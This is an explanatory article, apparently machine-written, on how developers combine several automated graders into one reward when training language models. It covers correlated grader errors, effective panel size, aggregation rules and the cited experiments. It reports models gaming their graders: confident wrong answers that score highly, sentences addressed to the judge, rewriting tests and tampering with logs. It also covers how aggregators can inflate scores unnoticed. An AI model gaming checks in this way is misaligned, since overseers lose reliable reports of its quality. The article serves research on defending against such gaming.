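# Combining several automated graders while keeping the aggregator separate from the model they grade

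## How graders, an aggregator and the graded model influence one another

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can score an answer by checking the result. Counselling, essays and long explanations can't be checked this way, and people can't read the hundreds of answers produced at every training step, so developers use automated graders. They often use several, because each has its own blind spots, and merge the scores into one number.

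The arrangement is useful only as long as the combined score depends on how good the answers are. In practice, developers tend to link the model in training to the system that scores it by building both from the same base model, training both on the same data, or adjusting the scoring while they watch how the model is doing. Any of these links can raise the scores without improving the answers.

The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *grader* is any automatic scorer of its outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates rule-based checkers, such as unit tests for code, from learned graders, and divides learned graders into those that output only a number and those that write a critique from which the score follows. Here, a *reward model* is a grader trained on preference data (pairs of answers with the better one marked)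 to output a number, and an *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score answers. The *aggregator* is the rule or trained model that combines several graders' scores into one. The *reward* is the single number that the policy is trained to increase.

### Four answers and three graders

Suppose a policy answers factual questions and has to cite a source. Three graders score each answer between 0 and 1: a reward model trained on readers' preferences, an LLM judge with instructions to rate accuracy, and a rule, which gives 1 if the cited source exists and 0 otherwise. The aggregator takes the plain average. For one question the policy writes four answers, with these invented scores:

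| Answer | Reward model | Judge | Rule | Average | Average minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct, plain, real source | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| 2. Wrong, long and confident, real source | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | +0.35 |
| 3. Correct, no source | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| 4. Wrong, short, no source | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.35 |

Answer 2 gets the highest average score. The reward model scores it highly for its length and the judge scores it highly for its confidence. The rule passes it because the source exists, although the source does not support the claim. Averaging does not remove this *shared error*, because all the graders make a mistake on the same output. If only the reward model had overrated answer 2, the other two graders would have lowered the average.

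### Two ways of raising the reward

The simpler method, *best-of-K*, draws K outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With K = 4, the user receives answer 2. The policy's parameters stay the same, and a larger K makes the search more intensive.

Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. For each sampled answer the algorithm works out which small change of the parameters would make that answer more probable, then takes a step of that kind, scaled by a number called the *advantage*. With θ for the parameters and π(yᵢ | x) for the probability that the policy gives answer yᵢ to question x, the step is proportional to

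Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇θ log π(yᵢ | x).

The training step makes an answer more likely if its advantage Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward affects the step only through the number Aᵢ, so computing the step doesn't require knowing how the graders work.

An answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which estimates the reward to expect. PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid needing that network. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* draws 64 answers per question and also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving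 Penalties*, draw 16 and use the undivided difference, which is shown in the last column of the table. The advantage then depends only on how an answer compares with the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In the example, GRPO pushes the policy hardest towards the confident wrong answer and away from the correct one without a source. Adding a constant to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, so it would not affect what the policy learns.

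Many training runs also penalize the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. For best-of-K, the divergence is log K − (K − 1)/K, which is about 0.6 for K = 4 and 5.9 for K = 1,000.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

*Reward hacking* is earning reward in a way the designers would not endorse. *Overoptimisation* is the measurable case, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Detecting it requires an *anchor*, an outside measure of true quality such as an exact checker or human labels. Human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of a long optimisation.

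Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the humans. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It marked the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and on its labels the three OpenAI researchers trained much smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy, by best-of-K and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score:

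- best-of-K: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β the decay. The best-of-K curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone by d = α/β. Gao and colleagues proposed the curve from data up to K = 1,000, then tested its prediction at K = 60,000 and found that it held.

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tests groups of reward models as a remedy, notes that scaling up a proxy is not always feasible. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did little more than stop the run early, although this result may depend on the settings. They also warn that one reward model may resemble another more than it resembles people, and that their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately.

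How far, then, can one optimise before the peak? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of preference data. In their model the gain in true quality cannot exceed roughly

σ √(2 · min{D, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, D the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Divergence beyond log(pM) buys nothing further and risks overoptimisation. On this account ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence, which is a poor rate of exchange. Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on M fitted very well (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though a plain logarithm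 reached 0.990. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed pool and trained no policy, so the rule is still untested in the setting where developers would most like to use it.

Newer and larger policies show the same pattern. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on a single reward model, once for clinical counselling and once for short stories. The reward climbed throughout both runs, but scores on outside benchmarks fell. The counselling score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last fifty steps, while the writing score fell from 58.9 to 56.0. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

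### Three optimisations that are easily confused

People speak loosely of "training against the graders", and the phrase covers three different things.

*Policy training* changes the policy to raise the aggregate. It happens whenever the aggregate serves as the reward, and it is the purpose of the set-up.

*Inflation* is a fault in which the aggregator changes so that the policy scores higher. It can happen if a programmer trains the aggregator's three weights with the same optimiser as the policy and the same objective of raising the average reward. On the four answers above, the reward model gives 0.55 on average, the judge 0.60 and the rule 0.50. Moving all the weight to the judge raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.60, although no answer has changed and the citation requirement no longer counts. An aggregator with more freedom could add a constant to every score. The constant would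 not affect GRPO's updates, but the reward curve would rise and the developer would have no reason to think anything was wrong. Inflation can also happen without gradients, if somebody tries ten sets of weights and keeps the one under which the policy looks best.

*Correction* retrains the aggregator, or a grader under it, on the policy's recent outputs to catch its errors. Whether to do this during a run is disputed. The argument for it is that a reward model trained on an early policy's answers later has to judge answers unlike any it has seen. *DeepSeekMath* retrained its reward model on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10% of older data, and the policy improved over two rounds, mostly in the first. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy four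 times, using small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model as labeller. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, most clearly when they kept the data from all earlier rounds. For most variants the gains diminished after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever they tried. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and reward model together and reports less reward hacking.

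Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had found, and the policy still hacked it.

The source of the correcting labels seems to matter a great deal. Wolf and colleagues took theirs from the gold model in every round. *Cooper* relies on the high precision of rule-based checks, and *DeepSeekMath* likewise used a rule to judge the answers in its reward-model data. In all three, the labels came from a source outside the training loop. Without such a source, the aggregator learns from labels shaped by the policy's own outputs or by related models, and correction can end up inflating scores. Baldo and colleagues' method is a partial exception. They keep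 the reward model *frozen*, so its parameters don't change while the policy trains, and a separate language model reads samples of the policy's answers and writes new penalties as recurring faults appear. The method uses no human labels, yet the counselling score late in training was 3.84 instead of 3.39.

### The routes of influence

Some influence is intended, because the graders have to read the policy's answers and the reward has to reach the policy. A *leak* is any route by which the policy, the graders or the aggregator influence one another despite an intended separation. There are three kinds of leak.

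If the graded model and the aggregator are part of the same differentiable program, a training step meant for one can change the other. The usual way to prevent this is a *stop-gradient*, which treats a quantity as a constant so that the step does not change whatever produced it.

**Shared models and data.** In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward model and the policy descend from the same base model. A grader that shares a base model with the policy may miss the mistakes the policy tends to make. A stop-gradient doesn't help, because the two models were already similar before training began. Training a grader on the policy's outputs also links the two. A team can also pass information between the graders, the aggregator and the policy by looking at the reward when it picks graders, weights or the final version of the policy.

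**What each part can read.** A policy with access to the test files can write code that satisfies only the tests, and an answer can include a sentence addressed to the judge. Wang and colleagues list cases in which models with access to tools rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs. Designers also choose whether the graders see the policy's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Graders can affect this text even when it is hidden from them. Baldo and colleagues found that habits the reward model had encouraged in the answers also spread to the reasoning, which it never scored.

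Because of these routes, a careful developer keeps at least one *held-out grader*, whose scores are left out of the reward and used only to check it.

### What separation cannot do

Closing every route by which the policy can influence the aggregator would keep the aggregator from drifting in the policy's favour, but the policy's training could still find errors the aggregator already has. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy stayed fixed and received no training signal from the policy. The gold score still fell, because finding the proxy's errors requires only its scores.

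In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic (reward 1, true value 1) earns more reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (reward 0, true value 2). They prove that if policies may act at random in any proportions, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. An aggregator that tells good policies from bad but doesn't rank them all exactly by true quality will therefore rank some worse policy above a better one.

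*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that such a standard is too restrictive to be useful, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definitions are conservative. The theorem proves that a worse policy with a higher reward exists, but not whether or how soon a given training run will reach it. Developers have some influence over that, starting with their choice of graders. An answer that one grader overrates gets a lower average score if the other two do not overrate it too.

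## Choosing graders whose mistakes differ

When all the graders overrate the same answers, ten graders together are barely more accurate than one. The correlation between graders' errors therefore matters more than the number of graders.

### The effective number of graders

Suppose J graders score on the same scale, and let eⱼ be the error of grader j on an answer: its score minus the answer's true quality. Each error averages zero over the policy's answers and has variance σ², and the average correlation between two graders' errors is ρ. The plain average of the scores then has the error ē = (e₁ + … + e_J)/J. Its variance is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

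Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J.

With unrelated errors the variance would be σ²/J. Correlated graders thus do the work of a smaller number of unrelated ones, the *effective number of graders*:

J_eff = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ].

The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s to correct for respondents who resemble one another. With ρ = 0.5, five graders count as 5/3 = 1.67 and fifty count as 50/25.5 = 1.96. As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation the graders never count as more than 2, however many there are.

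| Error correlation ρ | 5 graders count as | 50 graders count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.63 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The relevant correlation is between the graders' errors, not their scores. Two graders can give nearly identical scores because both are accurate or because both have the same bias. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of the answers' true quality.

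### Shared error and disagreement

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyze how correlated errors matter when something searches for high scores. They split each score into the answer's true quality, an offset shared by every answer to the same prompt, and an error that varies from answer to answer. The varying error can change which answer scores highest, but the offset can't, because it raises or lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt equally.

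Now suppose this error consists of a part c that all graders share and a part uⱼ that belongs to grader j alone, all of them independent of one another. Let D be the disagreement on an answer, meaning the average squared distance of the graders' scores from their mean. If the graders' offsets are equal, then

- Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- average D = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Averaging graders' scores reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. Disagreement measures only the individual errors, so a developer who picks the panel with less disagreement may pick a much worse one. For example, if five graders' errors each have variance 1 and 0.8 of that is shared, the average score has an error variance of 0.84 and the disagreement is 0.16. If none of it is shared, the error variance is only 0.2, but the disagreement is 0.8.

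Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistical method can recover the graders' shared error from the scores alone without further assumptions. Suppose h is a quantity that varies between answers and averages zero. Adding h to each answer's true quality q and subtracting it from every grader's error e leaves every score unchanged, because (q + h) + (e − h) = q + e. The disagreements between graders also stay the same, but the shared error is different. In the earlier example, the confident answer scored 0.9, 0.8 and 1. Those scores could come from a good answer that all three graders judged correctly or a bad one that all three overrated. To tell which, a developer needs an anchor or a defensible assumption about how the errors arise.

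### How much a search can gain from the errors

The answer that best-of-K selects tends to have a large positive error. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overstatement, which is the winner's score minus its true quality. Leaving out the offset, it is at most

√(2v log K),

where v is the variance of ē if the errors are Gaussian. In the proof, they show that for any positive λ the largest of K errors has an expected value of at most (log K)/λ + λv/2, then choose the λ that makes this smallest. The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error, so the bound applies to it too. The quality lost by not picking the truly best of the K answers is at most twice as large.

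With σ = 1, the bound comes to:

| Graders | v | K = 4 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.67 | 2.88 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.29 | 2.23 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.29 |

Increasing the number of answers from K = 4 to K = 64 multiplies the bound on overstatement by √3 for any panel. The bound for five graders with ρ = 0.5 at K = 64 is therefore higher than the bound for a single grader at K = 4. If the five graders' errors were uncorrelated, the developer could search 64 answers with a bound of 1.29, which the correlated panel already reaches at 4 answers.

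The theorem assumes that the graders' scores are on a common scale and that their errors average zero over the answers the policy draws. It also assumes that the errors are *sub-Gaussian*, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Measuring the variance does not establish this, because if a grader has a rare but enormous flaw, such as giving full marks to an empty answer, the measured variance can be far too small to use as v. The K errors need not be independent.

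A second version of the theorem allows the search to react to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and have thin tails given everything the search has seen. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated policy training can break this condition, because it moves the policy towards answers on which the graders are wrong. The bound therefore applies to best-of-K and gives no guarantee for reinforcement learning.

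The bound is also loose. When Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of J, K and ρ with Gaussian errors, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12%. The bound is more useful for comparing panels than for predicting how far off a score will be.

### Measuring shared error with two anchors

To estimate v, a developer has to compare the graders with true quality, which in practice means using human labels or a stronger judge as an anchor. These anchors have errors too. If an anchor reports q + η, where η is noise with variance τ² that is independent of the graders' errors, the panel's measured error is ē − η, and its variance is Var(ē) + τ². The same η is subtracted from every grader's error, so it looks like an error the graders share and doesn't change the disagreement between them.

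Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two anchors with noise η₁ and η₂. The developer measures the panel's average error ē against each anchor, which gives ē − η₁ and ē − η₂, and takes the covariance of the two results. If the two noises are unrelated to each other and to the graders' errors, the terms with η vanish and the covariance equals Var(ē). In a simulation with four graders and ρ = 0.5, the true Var(ē) was 0.625. With anchor noise of variance 1, the estimate was 1.626 using one anchor and 0.623 using two.

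The same algebra shows that when the condition fails because two anchors share noise with each other, some of that noise stays in the estimate and the panel looks worse than it is. If an anchor instead shares the graders' own mistake, the mistake cancels out of the measured error and the panel looks safe. This second failure is more dangerous, and using a language model as the anchor for other language models makes it more likely. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

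They had trouble finding two good anchors themselves. They compared the scores of two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. The rank correlation was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the two candidate anchors tended to rank answers in opposite orders where no exact checker exists. The correction has worked only in simulation.

Afrin and Shihab also turned the two-anchor estimate into a guaranteed upper limit on the errors, and tried it on mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was only 0.017. All 855 limits they computed were too loose to add any information beyond the range of the scale. A useful guarantee would have required roughly 100,000 pairs.

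### What averaging achieved with real reward models

In their main audit, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models: three versions of DeBERTa (an older and smaller language model), one built on Gemma and one built on Mistral. A 360-million-parameter policy wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. They measured true quality by whether an answer exactly matched the known solution, and they tested all 31 possible panels.

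On the 120 test problems, the panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced the overstatement, by 0.107 on the calibrated scale. Five other ways of choosing or combining the scores did no better than the plain average at picking correct answers. The panel picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although the 32 candidates included one for about 37%. Only about 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so these figures may not hold for stronger policies.

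In an earlier audit, four of these reward models, from three model families, had an effective number of about 1.5. Afrin and Shihab measured the models' errors against a single learned judge, and noise in that judge would lower the number. Compared with using one reward model, averaging the panel's scores reduced overstatement by about a third to a half, but reduced the loss of quality in the chosen answers by only 10 to 16%.

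They also tried using disagreement to choose training prompts. Over three training runs, choosing high-disagreement prompts gave slightly better results than choosing at random, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

An early way to get more varied reward models was to build them from separately pretrained language models, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google did in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then trained each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

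All 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary preference data, but they differed on the outputs that a search selects. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, while reward models from the same pretraining run gave inflated scores to each other's top choices. Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds produced summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five that differed only in the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for the average single model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, which could have inflated all three figures, but a separately prompted language model also ranked the ensemble with different pretraining seeds first on this task.

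Some hacks survived both kinds of ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source. Training for factual consistency produced short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so their average did too. New seeds had varied the reward models' individual errors, but all the models had learned from the same preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles than *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which had tested them on synthetic labels.

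### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Few developers will pretrain five models to get five graders. It is cheaper to use models from several companies, but recent measurements only weakly support the assumption that different data and methods lead to different errors.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, but on HELM accuracy mattered more than the company. Agreement there was about 5.5 points higher for each additional standard deviation of accuracy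 in either model, and 2.2 points higher when both models came from the same company.

Some of the measured agreement between models' mistakes probably comes from the questions, which a comparison with random guessing doesn't account for. A question with one tempting wrong option would lead unrelated models, and people, to the same mistake, and a wrong answer key makes all good models look mistaken together. Shared mistakes of this kind are still a problem for a panel of graders, because the policy being graded learns to write tempting wrong answers.

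In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure of similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. A developer who picks the best model from each company may therefore end up with graders that make similar mistakes. They also found that judges favour models similar to themselves, so a grader related to the policy may favour the policy's answers.

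Both papers mostly concern models answering questions. The most detailed measurements of models acting as judges come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators was taken as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

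All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. On the three datasets, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single judge reached 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%, although identifying that judge takes labelled data. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

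Kohli's checks answer most of the objection that sentences like these are often ambiguous and that a judge who disagrees with most annotators is not necessarily wrong. On items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent judges. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with fixed correct choices, they counted as 1.99.

Later measurements on other panels mostly support the same conclusion. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to validate labels for online shopping data, tested 21 combinations of model and prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges on RewardBench.

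| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, shopping data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, RewardBench | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), a panel of 32 judges counted as only about two votes on three sets of sentence pairs. These are all classification or preference tasks, and correlations could differ for graders that score long essays or code.

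Findings differ on how much changing the model family helps. In SynthAVE's panel, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so changing the family helped much more than changing the prompt. Kohli found almost no difference (about 0.44 against 0.39), and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most correlated. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a clear family effect on one dataset but could not explain shared errors in general by family, prompt style or training seed. Staying within a single family is the only consistently bad choice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 in juries made up only of Qwen3 models, which keeps the effective number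 of judges below 1.1 regardless of jury size. A mixture of families is a sensible default, but the developer still has to measure how much it helps.

### Choosing the next grader

If models from different companies share so many errors, adding a different kind of grader is more promising than adding another language model. An exact checker or a test suite makes mistakes because of what its programmer left out, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model to overrate the same answers.

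A small calculation shows how much this can be worth. Let V be the error variance of a panel's average, s² the error variance of a new grader, and γ the covariance between the new grader's error and the panel's. After the new grader joins on equal terms, the variance is

(J²V + s² + 2Jγ) / (J + 1)².

The average of five graders with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5 has error variance V = 0.6. Adding one more similar grader lowers V to 0.58. Adding one with unrelated errors lowers it to 0.44, while adding forty-five more similar graders would lower it only to 0.51. Even a much less accurate grader with unrelated errors improves the average more than another similar grader would, as long as its error variance is less than six times that of each original grader.

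Exact checks also miss some errors. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table, and the checker looked only at the last pair. It never rejected a correct answer, but it gave the same reward to wrong answers that ended in the right pair. In the earlier example of answers with citations, the rule checked only whether a source exists, so it accepted a wrong answer that the other two graders also misjudged. A rule that checked whether the source supports the claim would have caught it. A new grader should test something that the existing ones tend to miss.

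If an exact or source-based check is impractical to run on everything, it can be reserved for cases where the graders' agreement is least informative. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies judges that decide whether a text is factually correct without looking at sources. When these judges tend to miss the same false claims, their agreement is a weak sign that the text is correct, so the method checks high-risk acceptances against evidence.

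Before adding a grader, the developer should label a sample of outputs with an anchor, compute each grader's error, and compare the panel's error variance with and without the new grader. Kohli's estimates settled at about 200 items, which is enough for a rough comparison but far too few for the guarantee that Afrin and Shihab attempted. Kohli suggests caution when the effective number of graders is less than half the actual number, as it is for every panel in the table above. The effective number should not be the only criterion, because a grader that scores at random raises it while making the average worse. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel improved the vote's accuracy by 1.3 points.

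The sample should come from the policy in training and include its highest-scoring outputs, since training will make outputs like those more common. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models looked interchangeable on ordinary preference data, where only about 8% of answers contained a list. Lists later appeared in half of the policy's answers, and errors measured on the preference data would have done little to predict this.

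## Merging several scores for the same quality

An aggregator combines the graders' scores into one reward. In the simplest case, every grader estimates the same thing, such as whether an answer is correct, and the aggregator is a fixed formula. A developer can also train the aggregator, but that requires labelled data and introduces other risks.

### Putting the scores on one scale

If a reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is

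1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt changes none of the predictions, so two equally accurate reward models can differ by 5 on every answer to that prompt.

Such an offset doesn't harm the mean, since it shifts all answers to the prompt equally, but it can distort the minimum. If one of three graders scores everything 5 points below the others, the minimum is always that grader's score and the other two have no influence. The median has a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training of their reward models that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero. Graders trained on labels for single answers, such as "factual" or "not factual", don't need this correction.

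The spread of the scores matters too, even when taking the mean. A grader whose scores range from 0 to 10 has ten times the influence of one whose scores range from 0 to 1. The usual remedy is to subtract each grader's average score and divide by its standard deviation. To keep the aggregator separate, a developer should compute both numbers only once, on a fixed set of answers. If the code recomputes them on the policy's latest outputs, the policy changes the scale on which it is scored. With enough anchor labels, a developer can instead fit a curve from each grader's scores to true quality.

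### Four rules and three answers

Suppose J graders on a common scale give an answer the scores r₁, …, r_J. Four simple rules are:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_J)/J
- the median, which is the middle score
- the minimum, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, where the penalty is either the standard deviation of the scores or λ times their variance, for some chosen λ

Three graders score three answers. Answer A is decent, and all three graders give it 0.7. Answer B gets 0.95 from two graders and 0.3 from the third. Answer C is worthless, but it contains a trick that earns 0.95 from all three graders.

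| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean and the median rank B above A. The minimum reverses that order, as does the variance penalty once λ exceeds about 0.36. C gets the top score under every rule, though it ties with B under the median. When all the graders make the same mistake, their scores show no disagreement that a rule could use to correct it.

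Whether B should beat A depends on why the third grader gave it 0.3. If that grader malfunctioned and B is excellent, the median works well, because one wrong score, however far off, can't move the median outside the range of the other two. If B instead exploits a weakness that the other two graders have and the third lacks, the minimum is the right rule, because an exploit then has to work on every grader to earn a high score. The three scores are the same in both cases, so you have to choose a rule by guessing which kind of failure is more common.

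The choice of merging rule directly affects training. If GRPO drew exactly these three answers and did not divide by the standard deviation, A's advantage would be −0.09 under the mean, −0.17 under the median and +0.05 under the minimum. Training would therefore make answers like A less likely under the mean and median, but more likely under the minimum. C's advantage would be positive under all three rules.

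Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. Imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the harshest graders, but who pays a price β for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The lowest total the opponent can reach is

r̃ = −β log[(e^−r₁/β + … + e^−r_J/β) / J].

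If β is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and r̃ is close to the mean. As β approaches 0, all the weight moves to the lowest score and r̃ becomes the minimum. In between, r̃ is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the disagreement penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

For answer B with β = 1, the full formula gives 0.68 and the approximation gives 0.69. With β = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.41, but the approximation gives 0.26, which is lower than any grader's score, so no reweighting of the graders could produce it. Hahami and colleagues show the same fault with ten graders, two of which flag a suspicious answer. They still recommend the approximation as a default because small panels give poor estimates of the terms it leaves out. With five graders, though, the variance estimate is itself typically off by about 71%. They present a derivation without training runs, and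 they set β equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty only for simplicity.

A disagreement penalty can be adapted to a single reward model instead of a panel. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this in best-of-K by subtracting λ times an estimate of how uncertain the model's score is.

### Experiments with conservative rules

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and three colleagues, was the first systematic test of these rules on language models. They borrowed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judgement and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The gold model marked the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. Because human annotators often disagree, they also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped. On each version they trained five small reward models that differed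 only in their random seeds, then optimised the policy against the mean of their scores, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

The best-of-K experiments went up to K = 12,500. All three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) raised the final gold score compared with the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Only the mean still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels.

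Overoptimisation was harder to remove with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalising variance reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved far less. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with the smaller KL penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

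Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was evidently producing more and more answers that some reward models overrated and others did not, which the penalty should discourage.

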